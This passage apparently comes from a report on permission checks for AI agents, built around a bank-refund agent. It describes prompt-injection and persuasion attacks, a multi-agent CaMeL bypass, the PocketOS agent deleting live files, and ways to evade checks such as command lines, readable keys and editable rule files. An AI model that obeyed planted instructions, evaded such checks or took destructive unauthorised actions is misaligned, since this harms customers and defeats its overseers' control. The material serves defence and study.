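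Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases by agents. It uses *mandates*, digital statements of what an agent may buy, which the customer signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives a mandate can check the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the text. In the launch version, a customer who is present can sign for a specific basket and price, while one who will be absent can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and leave the purchase to the agent.

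A customer who signs for a specific basket of goods comes much closer to approving the exact purchase than one who signs a set of conditions. If she signs for "a washing machine under $600, delivered by Friday", the agent can meet every condition by buying a noisy machine that doesn't fit her kitchen. A merchant or bank can verify that the machine cost less than $600, but can't verify from the mandate that she would have chosen it.

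Researchers have proposed similar bindings for actions other than purchases. In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves an operation in a standard format, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and executes only that operation. Another, AIP, uses signed credentials that tie an agent's authority to specific calls. Either design should prevent a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, as long as the service doesn't also accept a broader credential.

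### When the request is vague

Suppose a supervisor at the bank tells the agent to "sort out this customer's complaint". Even with the supervisor's valid signature on that instruction, almost any refund or email would fit it. UT Austin's slides list as a common misunderstanding the belief that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it.

The agent first has to make the request specific. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration before authorising any action. At the bank, the agent could read the customer's record, find the duplicate fee, and prepare an $80 refund and a message to her. The supervisor would then consent to those two actions.

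Information the agent reads during a task can settle details without widening its authority. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user has approved Alice as a recipient. A trusted directory can establish her address, but a request in a retrieved document to copy Bob cannot make him a recipient. Similarly, the customer's record can establish her email address, but a payment reference cannot add another recipient.

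This procedure produces exact actions, but the model chooses them. The customer's main complaint might have been that the bank returned her rent payment when she had enough money in the account. An $80 refund wouldn't resolve that, yet every check would still pass, because the checks examine only the calls the agent proposes. Somebody who knows what she meant has to notice the omission. The software can help by showing her the proposed actions and asking whether they cover her complaint.

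She would soon tire of being asked about every call. Zhou and Zhang propose grouping the calls that carry out one decision, and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The refund and the email that confirms it could reasonably share one approval. A later email to her landlord would need a separate approval, and the bank would first have to extend the agent's authority.

### When the facts change before execution

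Suppose the agent prepares the refund at 10:00, a clerk at the customer's branch refunds the same fee at 10:05, and the customer agrees to the agent's refund at 10:10. Her consent is genuine and has not expired. The digest also matches, because the text of the refund has not changed. Checking the preconditions again reveals the problem. The software should then stop and prepare a new action, and UT Austin's slides warn against silently extending the old approval to cover the new facts.

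Software engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Checking again just before execution shortens the interval but doesn't eliminate it, since the clerk could post the refund half a second after the software checks. To close the interval, the payments system has to check for an earlier refund and post the new one in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem with two agents that share permission to buy one item. If both agents find the permission unused, they can each buy one. The system can prevent this by reserving the purchase for one agent in the same step as the check.

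Timeouts are harder to handle. If the payments system does not respond, the agent cannot tell whether the refund went through. A conventional program can retry with the same identifier, so the payments system can detect a duplicate. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may make a new plan after a timeout and change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. It might replace the $80 refund with two of $40, and if those carry new identifiers, the payments system cannot easily link them to the original. Withdrawing the approval would block further attempts, but it would not establish whether the first one succeeded. The bank has to query the payments system, and until it gets an answer it should treat the $80 as possibly paid.

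The recheck also covers only the preconditions that somebody thought to list. If the bank discovered at 10:05 that a thief was using the customer's login, the refund above would still go ahead, because neither of its two preconditions concerns the login.

### When two plans reach the same goal

After the refund, the agent could send the customer one line confirming it, or it could also paste three months of her transactions into the email to show that the fee appeared twice. Either email would settle the complaint, and a check that compared only the recipient would allow both, since both would go to her address. But the longer one would also put her rent, her pharmacy bills and her brother's name into a mailbox that her household reads.

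Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting an agent's authority should therefore begin with the choice of plan. They write *g* for the goal, Π_q(g) for the plans that achieve it to a required quality *q*, A(π) for the permissions that a plan π needs, and G for the permissions that the principal has granted. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

which means a plan that does the job well enough and needs no permission beyond those granted. In their example, an assistant can prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Software that trims a plan's unnecessary permissions might find nothing to remove from the plan that uses the outside service, because that plan needs all of them. The report itself does not.

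Both of the bank's emails would satisfy the formula. To choose between plans that qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each one requires. They accept that some plans can't be clearly ranked, such as one that opens a sensitive file on the user's own machine and another that sends less sensitive data to an outside company.

The bank could forbid lists of transactions in emails, but it would have to anticipate this case. Asking the customer to approve the exact email is only a partial safeguard, because if she sees only the longer version, she may approve it without realising that one line would have been enough.

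### Which parts of intent can be verified

Software can verify the parts of intent that someone has recorded in a form it can compare with the action. At the bank, these could include the login that gave consent, the amount, the account, the recipient, the expiry time and the listed preconditions. Zhou and Zhang express the general requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the policy the principal approved, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is the credentials and rules that put the policy into practice, E is the set of all effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. The formula requires that the policy permit every effect the controls allow. A credential for sending any mail fails this requirement when the policy names one recipient, even if the agent never writes to anyone else.

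A program can check the requirement only if the policy and the descriptions of effects use a logic simple enough for the program always to reach an answer. The translation must also include every resource that a call could reach, and the agent must have no way around the controls. In the file deletion, a check that took "the mirror folder" to mean only the mirror's own files would have failed the condition on the translation, because it would have left out the 48,218 files on the other side of the junctions.

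Other parts of intent are not recorded, so software has nothing to compare the action with. It cannot tell from a digest or a signature whether the customer wanted only an $80 refund when she asked for things to be put right, whether she would have preferred the shorter email, or whether she understood what she approved. She may not have thought about some of these questions until she saw the result. The bank can show her the exact action before it runs and ask whether it is what she wanted. Her answer is evidence of her intent, but it covers only what the bank showed her.

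## What counts as a permission check before an action

A bank could use the term "permission check" for code that compares each refund with a $100 limit, a second AI model that gives an opinion on the refund, or a log that someone reads afterwards. The bank can rely on only some of these to stop a refund it never authorised, and the criteria for telling which are much older than AI agents.

### The reference monitor

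In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its main worry was that a user with a valid login would write programs to reach other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. An AI agent makes these attempts through tool calls.

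The study set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- It runs on every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gives the third requirement the same weight as the others. If nobody can establish that the mechanism works in every case, there is "no basis for certifying a system as secure".

Anderson shows how a commercial computer of the time, the Honeywell HIS 635, failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, which mostly ran with that protection switched off, so the check did not cover every attempt. Counting the operating system as part of the check would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. An agent's software can have the same gap if the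 bank checks each tool call but one of the tools starts another program that nobody checks.

Anderson's list contains permissions such as "read" and "write". The bank needs more specific ones, because whether the agent may use `issue_refund` depends on the amount and the account.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. One that applies directly to agents is *complete mediation*, which means checking every access to every object, including while the system is starting up, recovering from a fault or under maintenance. Under this principle, software should also be cautious about reusing the stored result of an earlier check. If a bank suspends an agent at noon, a permission stored at 11:59 should no longer work.

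The other principle is refusal by default, which means the rules list what the agent may do and the check refuses everything else. This protects against mistakes in writing the rules. If someone forgets to list a permitted action, the agent is refused and somebody soon complains, whereas a forgotten entry in a list of forbidden actions lets the action through, possibly without anyone noticing. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the manual for a permission check in a toolkit for building agents, gives the example of a rule that forbids installing software in an environment called "production". That rule would still allow installation in "prod" or "Production", but a rule that lists the permitted environments refuses both.

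### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke published in March 2026, applies these ideas to tool calls in enough detail to work through by hand. Its central function is

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L).

T is the tool call, with its name, arguments and context. P is the *passport*, a digitally signed record of what one agent may do. Π is a *policy pack*, a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. The function returns a signed log entry L and a decision D, which is ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE. ESCALATE would refer the call to a person, but Uchibeke's software does not implement it yet.

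In a simplified form, the bank's agent might have this passport:

```
{
  "agent_id": "bank-service-agent",
  "status": "active",
  "assurance_level": "L2",
  "capabilities": ["records.read", "payments.refund", "messages.send"],
  "limits": {
    "max_per_tx": 100,
    "supported": ["USD"],
    "codes": ["duplicate_fee", "bank_error"]
  }
}
```

The *framework*, which is the software that runs the agent's loop, calls the function before each tool call and waits for the answer. Uchibeke lists five properties that the function should have:

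- *Determinism.* The same call, passport and rules always produce the same decision. No AI model takes part in it.
- *Completeness.* Every valid set of inputs produces a decision. This is narrower than complete mediation, because it covers only calls that reach the function.
- *Fail closed.* If the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or the rules are unavailable, the decision is DENY.
- *Non-bypassability.* A tool call cannot run unless the decision is ALLOW.
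- *Auditability.* Every decision produces a signed log entry.

A deterministic permission check can still enforce the wrong limit. If an employee types 1000 instead of 100 as the refund limit in the passport, the function will allow a $500 refund every time.

### A $500 refund, step by step

Suppose the customer with the duplicate $80 fee persuades the agent that the bank owes her $500, and the model calls `issue_refund` with that amount. Uchibeke's algorithm runs these tests in order and stops at the first failure.

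| Step | Test | If the test fails | The $500 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the passport active? | DENY | Yes |
| 2 | Does the passport list this capability? | DENY | Yes, `payments.refund` |
| 3 | Is there a policy pack for it? | DENY | Yes, the refund pack |
| 4 | Does the passport's assurance level reach the pack's minimum? | DENY | Yes, both are L2 |
| 5 | Is the amount within the maximum? | DENY | No, 500 is more than 100. The decision is DENY, with the code `oap.limit_exceeded` |
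| 6 | Does the passport support the currency? | DENY | Not reached |
| 7 | Is the reason code on the list? | DENY | Not reached |
| 8 | Can the action go ahead without a person's approval? | ESCALATE | Not reached |
| 9 | No tests remain, so the decision is ALLOW | | Not reached |

The refund function never runs, and the payments system receives no request. The model gets the code and a short explanation, which it can pass on to the customer. Her persuasiveness makes no difference, because none of the tests uses what she said.

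An $80 refund passes every test in Uchibeke's sample refund pack. The pack does not require an account number or check one against anything, so an $80 refund to a stranger's account would also pass unless the bank added a rule. The function also evaluates each call separately, so it would allow five refunds of $100. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness and plans to address it with rules that span several calls.

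The assurance level in step 4 records how thoroughly someone has verified who runs the agent. L2 requires only a verified GitHub account. That would be weak justification for letting a stranger's agent pay out money, but a bank that issues a passport to its own agent already knows who runs it.

### What the check has to trust

The function is easy to verify because a policy pack typically has three to eight rules, which only compare numbers and look up items in lists. Anderson's other two requirements depend on the software around the function. Uchibeke assumes that the framework calls the check before each tool call, that the policy engine runs as specified, and that nobody has compromised the signing keys. The first assumption matters most. Uchibeke concedes that the algorithm cannot prove it, and that an attacker who controls the framework can skip the check.

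An agent can also get around a check without any attacker, for instance by using the command line, as the PocketOS agent did. Uchibeke's version for Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, runs before each command, so it would have received the agent's command. But a command can contain almost any text, and a rule would have had to recognise the deletion request inside it. With the bank's three tools, by contrast, the check receives an amount and an account in labelled fields.

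Anderson warned that security added to a finished system has little chance of working, but some permission checks for agents are added this way. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that a developer can install with two lines of code. It modifies the software libraries through which agents call tools, so that each call waits for a decision. This is convenient and may be the only practical option for an agent already in use, but it does not protect against calls made outside those libraries.

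Where the bank keeps its payments key matters as much as the check itself. If only the function behind the check holds the key, the payments system rejects any request that bypasses the check, because the request has no key. If the agent can also read the key from a file, it can avoid the check.

The rules need similar protection. Strands Agents recommends keeping them in files on disk for agents in regular use. An agent that could edit any file, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, could raise its own limit, and the new limit would apply the next time the software loaded the rules. The bank's agent has no tool for editing files.

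Checking some arguments in a tool call also requires more trust in the model than checking others. A check on the amount is reliable if the payments system receives the same number. The reason code only reflects the model's reading of the record, so a call can pass step 7 even if the model misread it.

In two respects, Uchibeke's own system is weaker than the five properties suggest. Suspending a passport can take up to 30 seconds to take effect, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The software also saves the log entry after returning the decision, so a crash between those two steps could presumably leave a refund with no stored record.

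### Training, guard models, sandboxes and logs

Several other controls could also act on the $500 refund, at different points and with different results.

Training is the first safeguard. A well-trained model may follow the $100 limit in its instructions and refuse to write a call that exceeds it. This is the best outcome, since the customer gets an answer at once and the bank has nothing to block. But training can fail, and it has no further effect once the model has written the call.

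A guard model would read the proposed refund and judge whether it looked acceptable. Uchibeke expects it to treat the refund as an ordinary payment request and let it through. That seems a little unfair, because it assumes that the guard model's instructions leave out the limit. If they included it, the model would probably catch a plain $500 refund, and it might detect things that no rule mentions, such as a customer coaching the agent on what to write. However, its answer can vary, and text that misled the agent may mislead the guard model too.

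Some checks look for signs of an attack without using a model. AEGIS searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 patterns, such as fragments of database commands that attackers often use. A call to refund $500 contains none of these patterns, so it would pass the search. AEGIS also lets developers write policies, which could set the refund limit.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. The bank's sandbox would have to let the agent reach the payments system to issue any refund, so the $500 refund would still go through. Sandboxes are better suited to agents that run code. A sandbox that confined the coding agent's clean-up script to its test folder might have saved the 48,218 live files, if it applied that limit to the real files the junctions pointed to. Uchibeke recommends both a sandbox and a permission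 check for agents that handle money, data or code, but a sandbox would add less for an agent with three tools and no command line.

The line between sandboxes and tool permissions is getting less clear. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains why NVIDIA's sandbox, OpenShell, is adopting Cedar, the language AWS uses for tool permissions. But to enforce a bank's refund limit, the sandbox would still need access to the refund amount, and somebody would have to write the rule.

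A log would record the $500 payment only after the agent had made it, when the money was already in the customer's account and the bank would have to ask for it back. Yuan and colleagues criticize several commercial monitoring products for recording a call only after the agent has attempted it. A log is more useful for the 500 wrong refunds of $80 described earlier, because someone reading the entries together could spot the pattern.

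OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists ten main risks for agents. By Uchibeke's own assessment, the Open Agent Passport's permission check covers one of them fully and seven partly. It doesn't cover the other two, which concern false information in an agent's sources and the mishandling of what a model writes.

### The Vault contest

Uchibeke's main evidence comes from APort Vault, a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions. In the first of its five tiers, the policy allowed any recipient and high amounts, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In the fifth, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

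The first figure mostly measures the model's behavior, because the policy denied only five of the 586 transfer requests that reached it. In the other 202 of the 788 attempts, the model never requested a transfer that reached the check. Entrants therefore persuaded the model to request a transfer about three times in four. This is good evidence that a bank shouldn't rely on that model alone against people trying to fool it. Other models may do better or worse, and Uchibeke does not name the one used in the contest.

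The fifth tier's policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the algorithm refused every call at step 2, regardless of what anyone had said to the model. The zero at that tier confirms that the software applied the policy in all 1,911 decisions, even when the model had been persuaded. But an agent with no capabilities cannot do any useful work, so the result doesn't show that a check can block bad transfers while letting good ones through.

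It is not even certain that this was the policy. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke writes that the fifth tier permitted transfers to listed recipients within set limits. The published counts fit that second description better. All 1,911 decisions at the fifth tier were denials, and 150 of those were for malformed requests. The whole contest had only 1,453 denials for a missing capability. Even if every one of those came from the fifth tier, at least 308 denials there had some other cause:

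1,911 − 150 − 1,453 = 308.

An agent with no capabilities should not have produced them unless the policy changed during the contest or the software ran its tests in a different order from the published algorithm.

The three middle tiers would be more informative because their policies, like a bank's, evidently allowed many transfers and refused others. Subtracting the first and fifth tiers from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions, of which 503 were denials. Uchibeke gives no success rates for these middle tiers.

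Entrants also chose which tier to attempt, so the groups may have differed in skill or patience. Uchibeke reports that the fifth tier attracted more persistent attackers, which if anything counts in favour of the check. A more serious limitation is that entrants mostly tried persuasion and seldom attacked the surrounding software, so the contest hardly tested the most important assumption, that the framework always calls the check. Anderson made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that the Air Force used to attack its systems, arguing that when such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

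Uchibeke discloses being the founder of APort, the company that develops the software and runs the contest. Uchibeke has also promised to release the anonymised data, which outside researchers could then use to examine the middle tiers.

Yuan and colleagues' test is closer to what a bank needs because it counted both blocked attacks and blocked legitimate work. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries that contained the word "or" in a suspicious position. The attacks came from published techniques, which AEGIS's patterns were presumably written to catch, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

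### How much delay it adds

Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, and 99% took less than about 77 milliseconds. These figures exclude network travel time to and from the server. Running the check on the agent's own machine was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate program. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds on a local installation.

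The $80 refund conversation needs three tool calls, to read the record, pay the refund and send the confirmation. At Uchibeke's median time per check, the three checks would add about 160 milliseconds, plus network time. Yuan and colleagues put a model's typical response time at one to 30 seconds, so the customer is unlikely to notice the delay.

The delay is therefore a weak argument against permission checks, and outages are a stronger one. A check that fails closed blocks every refund during an outage, including the ones the bank owes. Operators can set Uchibeke's software to let calls through during an outage, but this setting is meant for development and for moving between systems. Uchibeke has tested only about 1,000 simultaneous checks and says that a large company's loads would need separate tests.

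### Two deployed versions

AWS made a permission check available to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, a separate service that compares each call with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language. The gateway blocks every call by default and allows one only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, according to AWS's *Policy Overview*.

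The bank's refund limit might look like this in Cedar, if the refund tool took amounts in cents:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTools___issue_refund",
  resource is AgentCore::Gateway
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account") &&
  context.input.account == principal.getTag("account") &&
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
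};
```

The rule compares the account in the tool call, which the model writes, with the account in the customer's login token, which the model cannot alter. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws the same distinction. If the model copies the wrong customer's account number, the two differ and the gateway refuses the refund. The gateway also refuses the $500 refund because no `permit` rule matches it, even though no rule explicitly forbids large refunds. It can also hide from the model any tool that the rules would always refuse.

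The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with a command line and a stray token could avoid it.

The check also cannot verify that the arguments are true. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but takes the order date from the tool call. If the model gets the date wrong, the rule could allow a refund it was meant to block. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the information available to a rule is mainly the caller's identity and the call's arguments. It does not include the customer's transactions, so a rule cannot establish that the bank charged her twice. The refund function would have to look that up.

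The LOG_ONLY setting is another possible gap. It makes the gateway evaluate each call and record the decision without enforcing it. AWS sensibly recommends this for testing rules on live traffic, but while it is on, the bank has a log and no permission check. The gateway would record a refusal for the $500 refund, but the refund would still go through.

AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier calls in a session. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these rules can also use scores from other services, such as an estimate of how likely a text is to be a prompt injection. A rule that refuses any call scoring above 0.8 always treats the same score the same way. But if a guard model produces the score, that part of the decision is only as reliable as the model.

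Strands Agents also uses Cedar, but runs the check inside the agent's own program. This is simpler to set up than a separate gateway, and a bank could use both. The check denies the call if it cannot identify the user or if the policy engine fails. Developers also write small functions that look up details such as the user's role, and choose what happens if one crashes. By default, the software stops with an error, but a setting called `proceed` lets the tool call run anyway. A developer might choose it to keep processing refunds during a fault, and the bank's agent could then issue refunds without a completed check.

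## Which rules a check can enforce, and who writes them

A permission check can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on. The $100 limit on the bank's agent depends on one number in the tool call. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, where a piece of text came from, or whether a recommendation is good. Rules lower in this table are harder for software to apply.

| Rule for the bank's agent | What the check must know |
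|---|---|
| Refund at most $100 at a time | The call itself |
| Refund each customer at most $100 a day | The calls that came before |
| Do not put account details in emails to outsiders | Where the text of the email came from |
| Recommend a savings account only if it suits the customer | What a competent adviser would think |

### Rules about one call

The check that refused the $500 refund applied rules of this kind. Uchibeke deliberately allows nothing more complicated, so the check can't enforce some ordinary business rules, such as one that allows a payment only if the caller's manager has approved it, the account is in the same jurisdiction, and the amount is below a 30-day average.

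### Rules about earlier calls

One of Uchibeke's sample passports lets an agent pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a day. If someone persuaded this agent to move $40,000, the check would refuse a single payment of that size. But a check that evaluates each call separately would allow eight payments of $5,000, which add up to the same amount.

A check that keeps a running total for the day refuses the sixth payment because the first five have used up the $25,000 daily cap. This limits the loss, but the check doesn't detect that the first five payments were also wrong. Uchibeke calls this kind of attack "structuring". The passport has a field for the daily cap, but the published algorithm keeps no running total to compare with it.

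A running total is easy to get wrong. If it restarts at midnight, the agent can pay $25,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $25,000 ten minutes later, so the check should total the previous 24 hours. If the bank keeps a separate total for each chat, a customer can open five chats and get five times the cap. Two payments that arrive together can also each pass the check even though their sum exceeds the cap, as with the two agents that shared permission to buy one item. Zhou and Zhang's system, Bounded Agents, tracks budgets and refuses prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on calls one at a time.

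Other rules about history concern order, such as requiring the agent to read a customer's record before refunding her. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE to check rules like these, and describe it in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. FORGE (formerly PCAS, or Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems) records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to earlier events that may have influenced it. Before a call runs, FORGE applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, to facts about the call, the user's identity and the linked events. It blocks the call if any rule derives "deny".

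The most relevant test for a bank used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer, with hundreds of lines of written rules on matters such as cancellations and refunds. Three models attempted the tasks with the rules in their instructions, once with FORGE and once without. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The gains came where FORGE had blocked an action. It returns a reason with each refusal, and the agent can then try a permitted action. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks.

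Uchibeke cites a more striking result for PCAS, in which policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the runs where the check was active. If so, the remaining 7% must have another cause, perhaps unfinished tasks. The τ²-Bench figures are a better guide to what a bank would gain, because they measure whether the agent completed the task.

In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents researching drug side effects had to register for approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without the check and none with it, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with the check. The average trial took 67 seconds with the check, up from 59, because the agents had to go back and register.

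### Rules about where data comes from and where it goes

Suppose the bank also lets its agent email merchants about disputed charges. An email that quotes the disputed charge is acceptable, but the check should block one that also gives the customer's balance because the agent followed a stranger's instruction in a payment reference. Both emails use the same tool and go to the same permitted address, so the check has to take into account what went into the text.

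Adapted to the bank, FORGE's policy for such cases takes five rules, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x) :- ContainsPaymentReference(x).
Tainted(x) :- InfluencedBy(x, y), Tainted(y).
Secret(x)  :- ContainsAccountDetails(x).
Secret(x)  :- InfluencedBy(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- EmailToOutsider(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

The first two rules mark an event as tainted if it contains a payment reference or if something tainted influenced it, however many steps back. The next two do the same for secrets. The last rule stops any message that carries both marks from reaching an outsider.

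Palumbo and colleagues tested their version on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, by asking it to summarise a document containing planted instructions to leak secret files. The agent leaked the files in all five trials when the only safeguard was a warning in its instructions. It leaked nothing when the rules were enforced, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

The bank would have trouble using these rules as they stand. `read_record` returns the customer's balance and strangers' payment references together, and FORGE treats whatever a model writes as possibly dependent on everything it has read. Once the model has read the record, every email to a merchant would count as both tainted and secret, even the harmless ones. The bank would have to label the parts of the record separately and find a way to keep them apart.

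CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data when the program needs something from it. For the duplicate fee, the program might be:

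```
record = read_record(customer)
fee    = quarantined_model("Find the duplicate fee", record)
issue_refund(customer.account, fee)
send_message(customer.email, "We have refunded the fee.")
```

A planted instruction in the record cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the program already exists when CaMeL fetches the record. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return 800 instead of 80. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. The bank's $100 limit would stop an $800 refund, but a false figure of $90 would pass unless the policy required the amount to match a fee in the bank's own ledger.

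*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, with "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, call the reduction in completed tasks comparatively modest. A fixed program also makes CaMeL less flexible. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that it supports only tasks that the user sets in a single message, which would be awkward for a customer who adds details during the chat.

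Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants and told a third agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL, but with its rules about data switched off. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents handled the instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

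The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The vulnerability is therefore real, but the test's attacks rarely exploited it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was smaller for more capable models.

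### Rules that need judgement

A list of permitted values cannot determine whether a savings account suits a customer or whether a reply to her complaint is fair. The bank can write a substitute rule, such as requiring the agent to record her income and savings goals before recommending anything. A check can enforce this rule by looking at the agent's earlier tool calls, but the agent can record everything correctly and still give bad advice.

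Another option is to have a guard model do that part of the check. Tiffany and colleagues limit the risk by asking it narrow questions. If a user wants an agent to email Alice a summary of some notes, ordinary rules fix the recipient and allow one email, and the model compares the summary with the notes. Malicious text in the notes could cause the model to accept a false summary, but it could not add a recipient, because the model's answer can only narrow what the other rules allow.

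However, the rules are still weak in cases that require judgement. In their tests, more than 80% of the attacks their rules missed depended on the meaning of a text, such as what the agent wrote in a file or message.

### What a check cannot enforce by refusing

Some rules are out of reach even with complete information. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. Write p(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule". An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

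- *It judges each run on its own.* The monitor sees only the run in front of it, and cannot compare it with others that might have happened.
- *A violation is permanent.* If p(τ) is false for the steps τ so far, p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a bad start continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- *A violation shows at a definite point.* If p(σ) is false, there is some step i by which the run has already broken the rule.

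Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions *safety properties*. The refund limit is one, because the violation can be detected at the call for $101, and the daily cap is another.

A monitor cannot enforce a duty to refund every duplicate fee. However long the agent has done nothing, it could still pay at the next step, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

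Suppose the bank must answer complaints within 15 days. A monitor can detect a breach at the end of the fifteenth day but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore distinguish steps a monitor can block from steps it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can block the login. But it cannot enforce a rule that every request must be followed by a delivery within three minutes, because it can only record the failure when the time runs out.

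Rules about influence fail the first condition. Whether one piece of data affected another depends on what would have happened if the first had been different. Schneider makes this point about leaks of secret information, and it also applies to a rule that a customer's nationality must not influence her refund. One refused refund cannot show whether the agent would have paid a customer of another nationality. The bank could instead forbid the agent from seeing her nationality. A check can enforce this stricter rule, although her name might still reveal her nationality.

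Institutions also have duties that begin when they do something permitted. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who may read a regulated dataset but must log the access within 60 seconds. The paper notes that Cedar, the language in AWS's check, cannot express such a duty. Its prototype, AgenticRei, attaches the duty to the permission, sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. But the agent must still carry out the duty, and the model can still omit or misinterpret it.

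Software that can act as well as refuse can enforce more rules. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the EU's data protection law, describes a monitor that can order a system to erase a person's data. Similarly, if the agent has not refunded a confirmed duplicate fee by the end of the day, a bank could have a conventional program refund it. This works when the bank can specify the right action in advance. The program could send a letter about the complaint on the fourteenth day, but it could not ensure that the letter answered the complaint properly.

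### Rules that staff write

The bank's staff know what the rules are for and can read a short policy before it takes effect, but they can still leave things out. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "sending" covers every way to send one, and some of those ways may be hard to find. A rule about health records has a similar problem if its author has to list every type of record. Joshi and colleagues address this with a hierarchy of categories, so a rule on protected health information automatically covers a new type of children's cancer record once somebody puts it in the right category.

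Rules can also conflict. The bank might forbid refunds above $100 but let a supervisor authorise one of $140. In Cedar and FORGE, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the rule writer has to write the exception into the prohibition. AgenticRei lets the rule writer state that the supervisor's permission takes priority and name whose signature counts as proof of that permission.

If a rule is wrong, the bank is responsible for it. SR 26-2, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, does not cover AI agents, but Joshi and colleagues note that it makes each institution responsible for governing the systems the guidance excludes. It can be harder to establish who is responsible within the bank. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms where separate teams own the model, the infrastructure and the policy, and where staff gradually relax the limits until nobody can reconstruct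 who authorised an action. AgenticRei stores a fingerprint of the current policy with each decision, which identifies the rules in force at the time, but the bank would also need a record of who approved them.

### Rules that a model derives from documents

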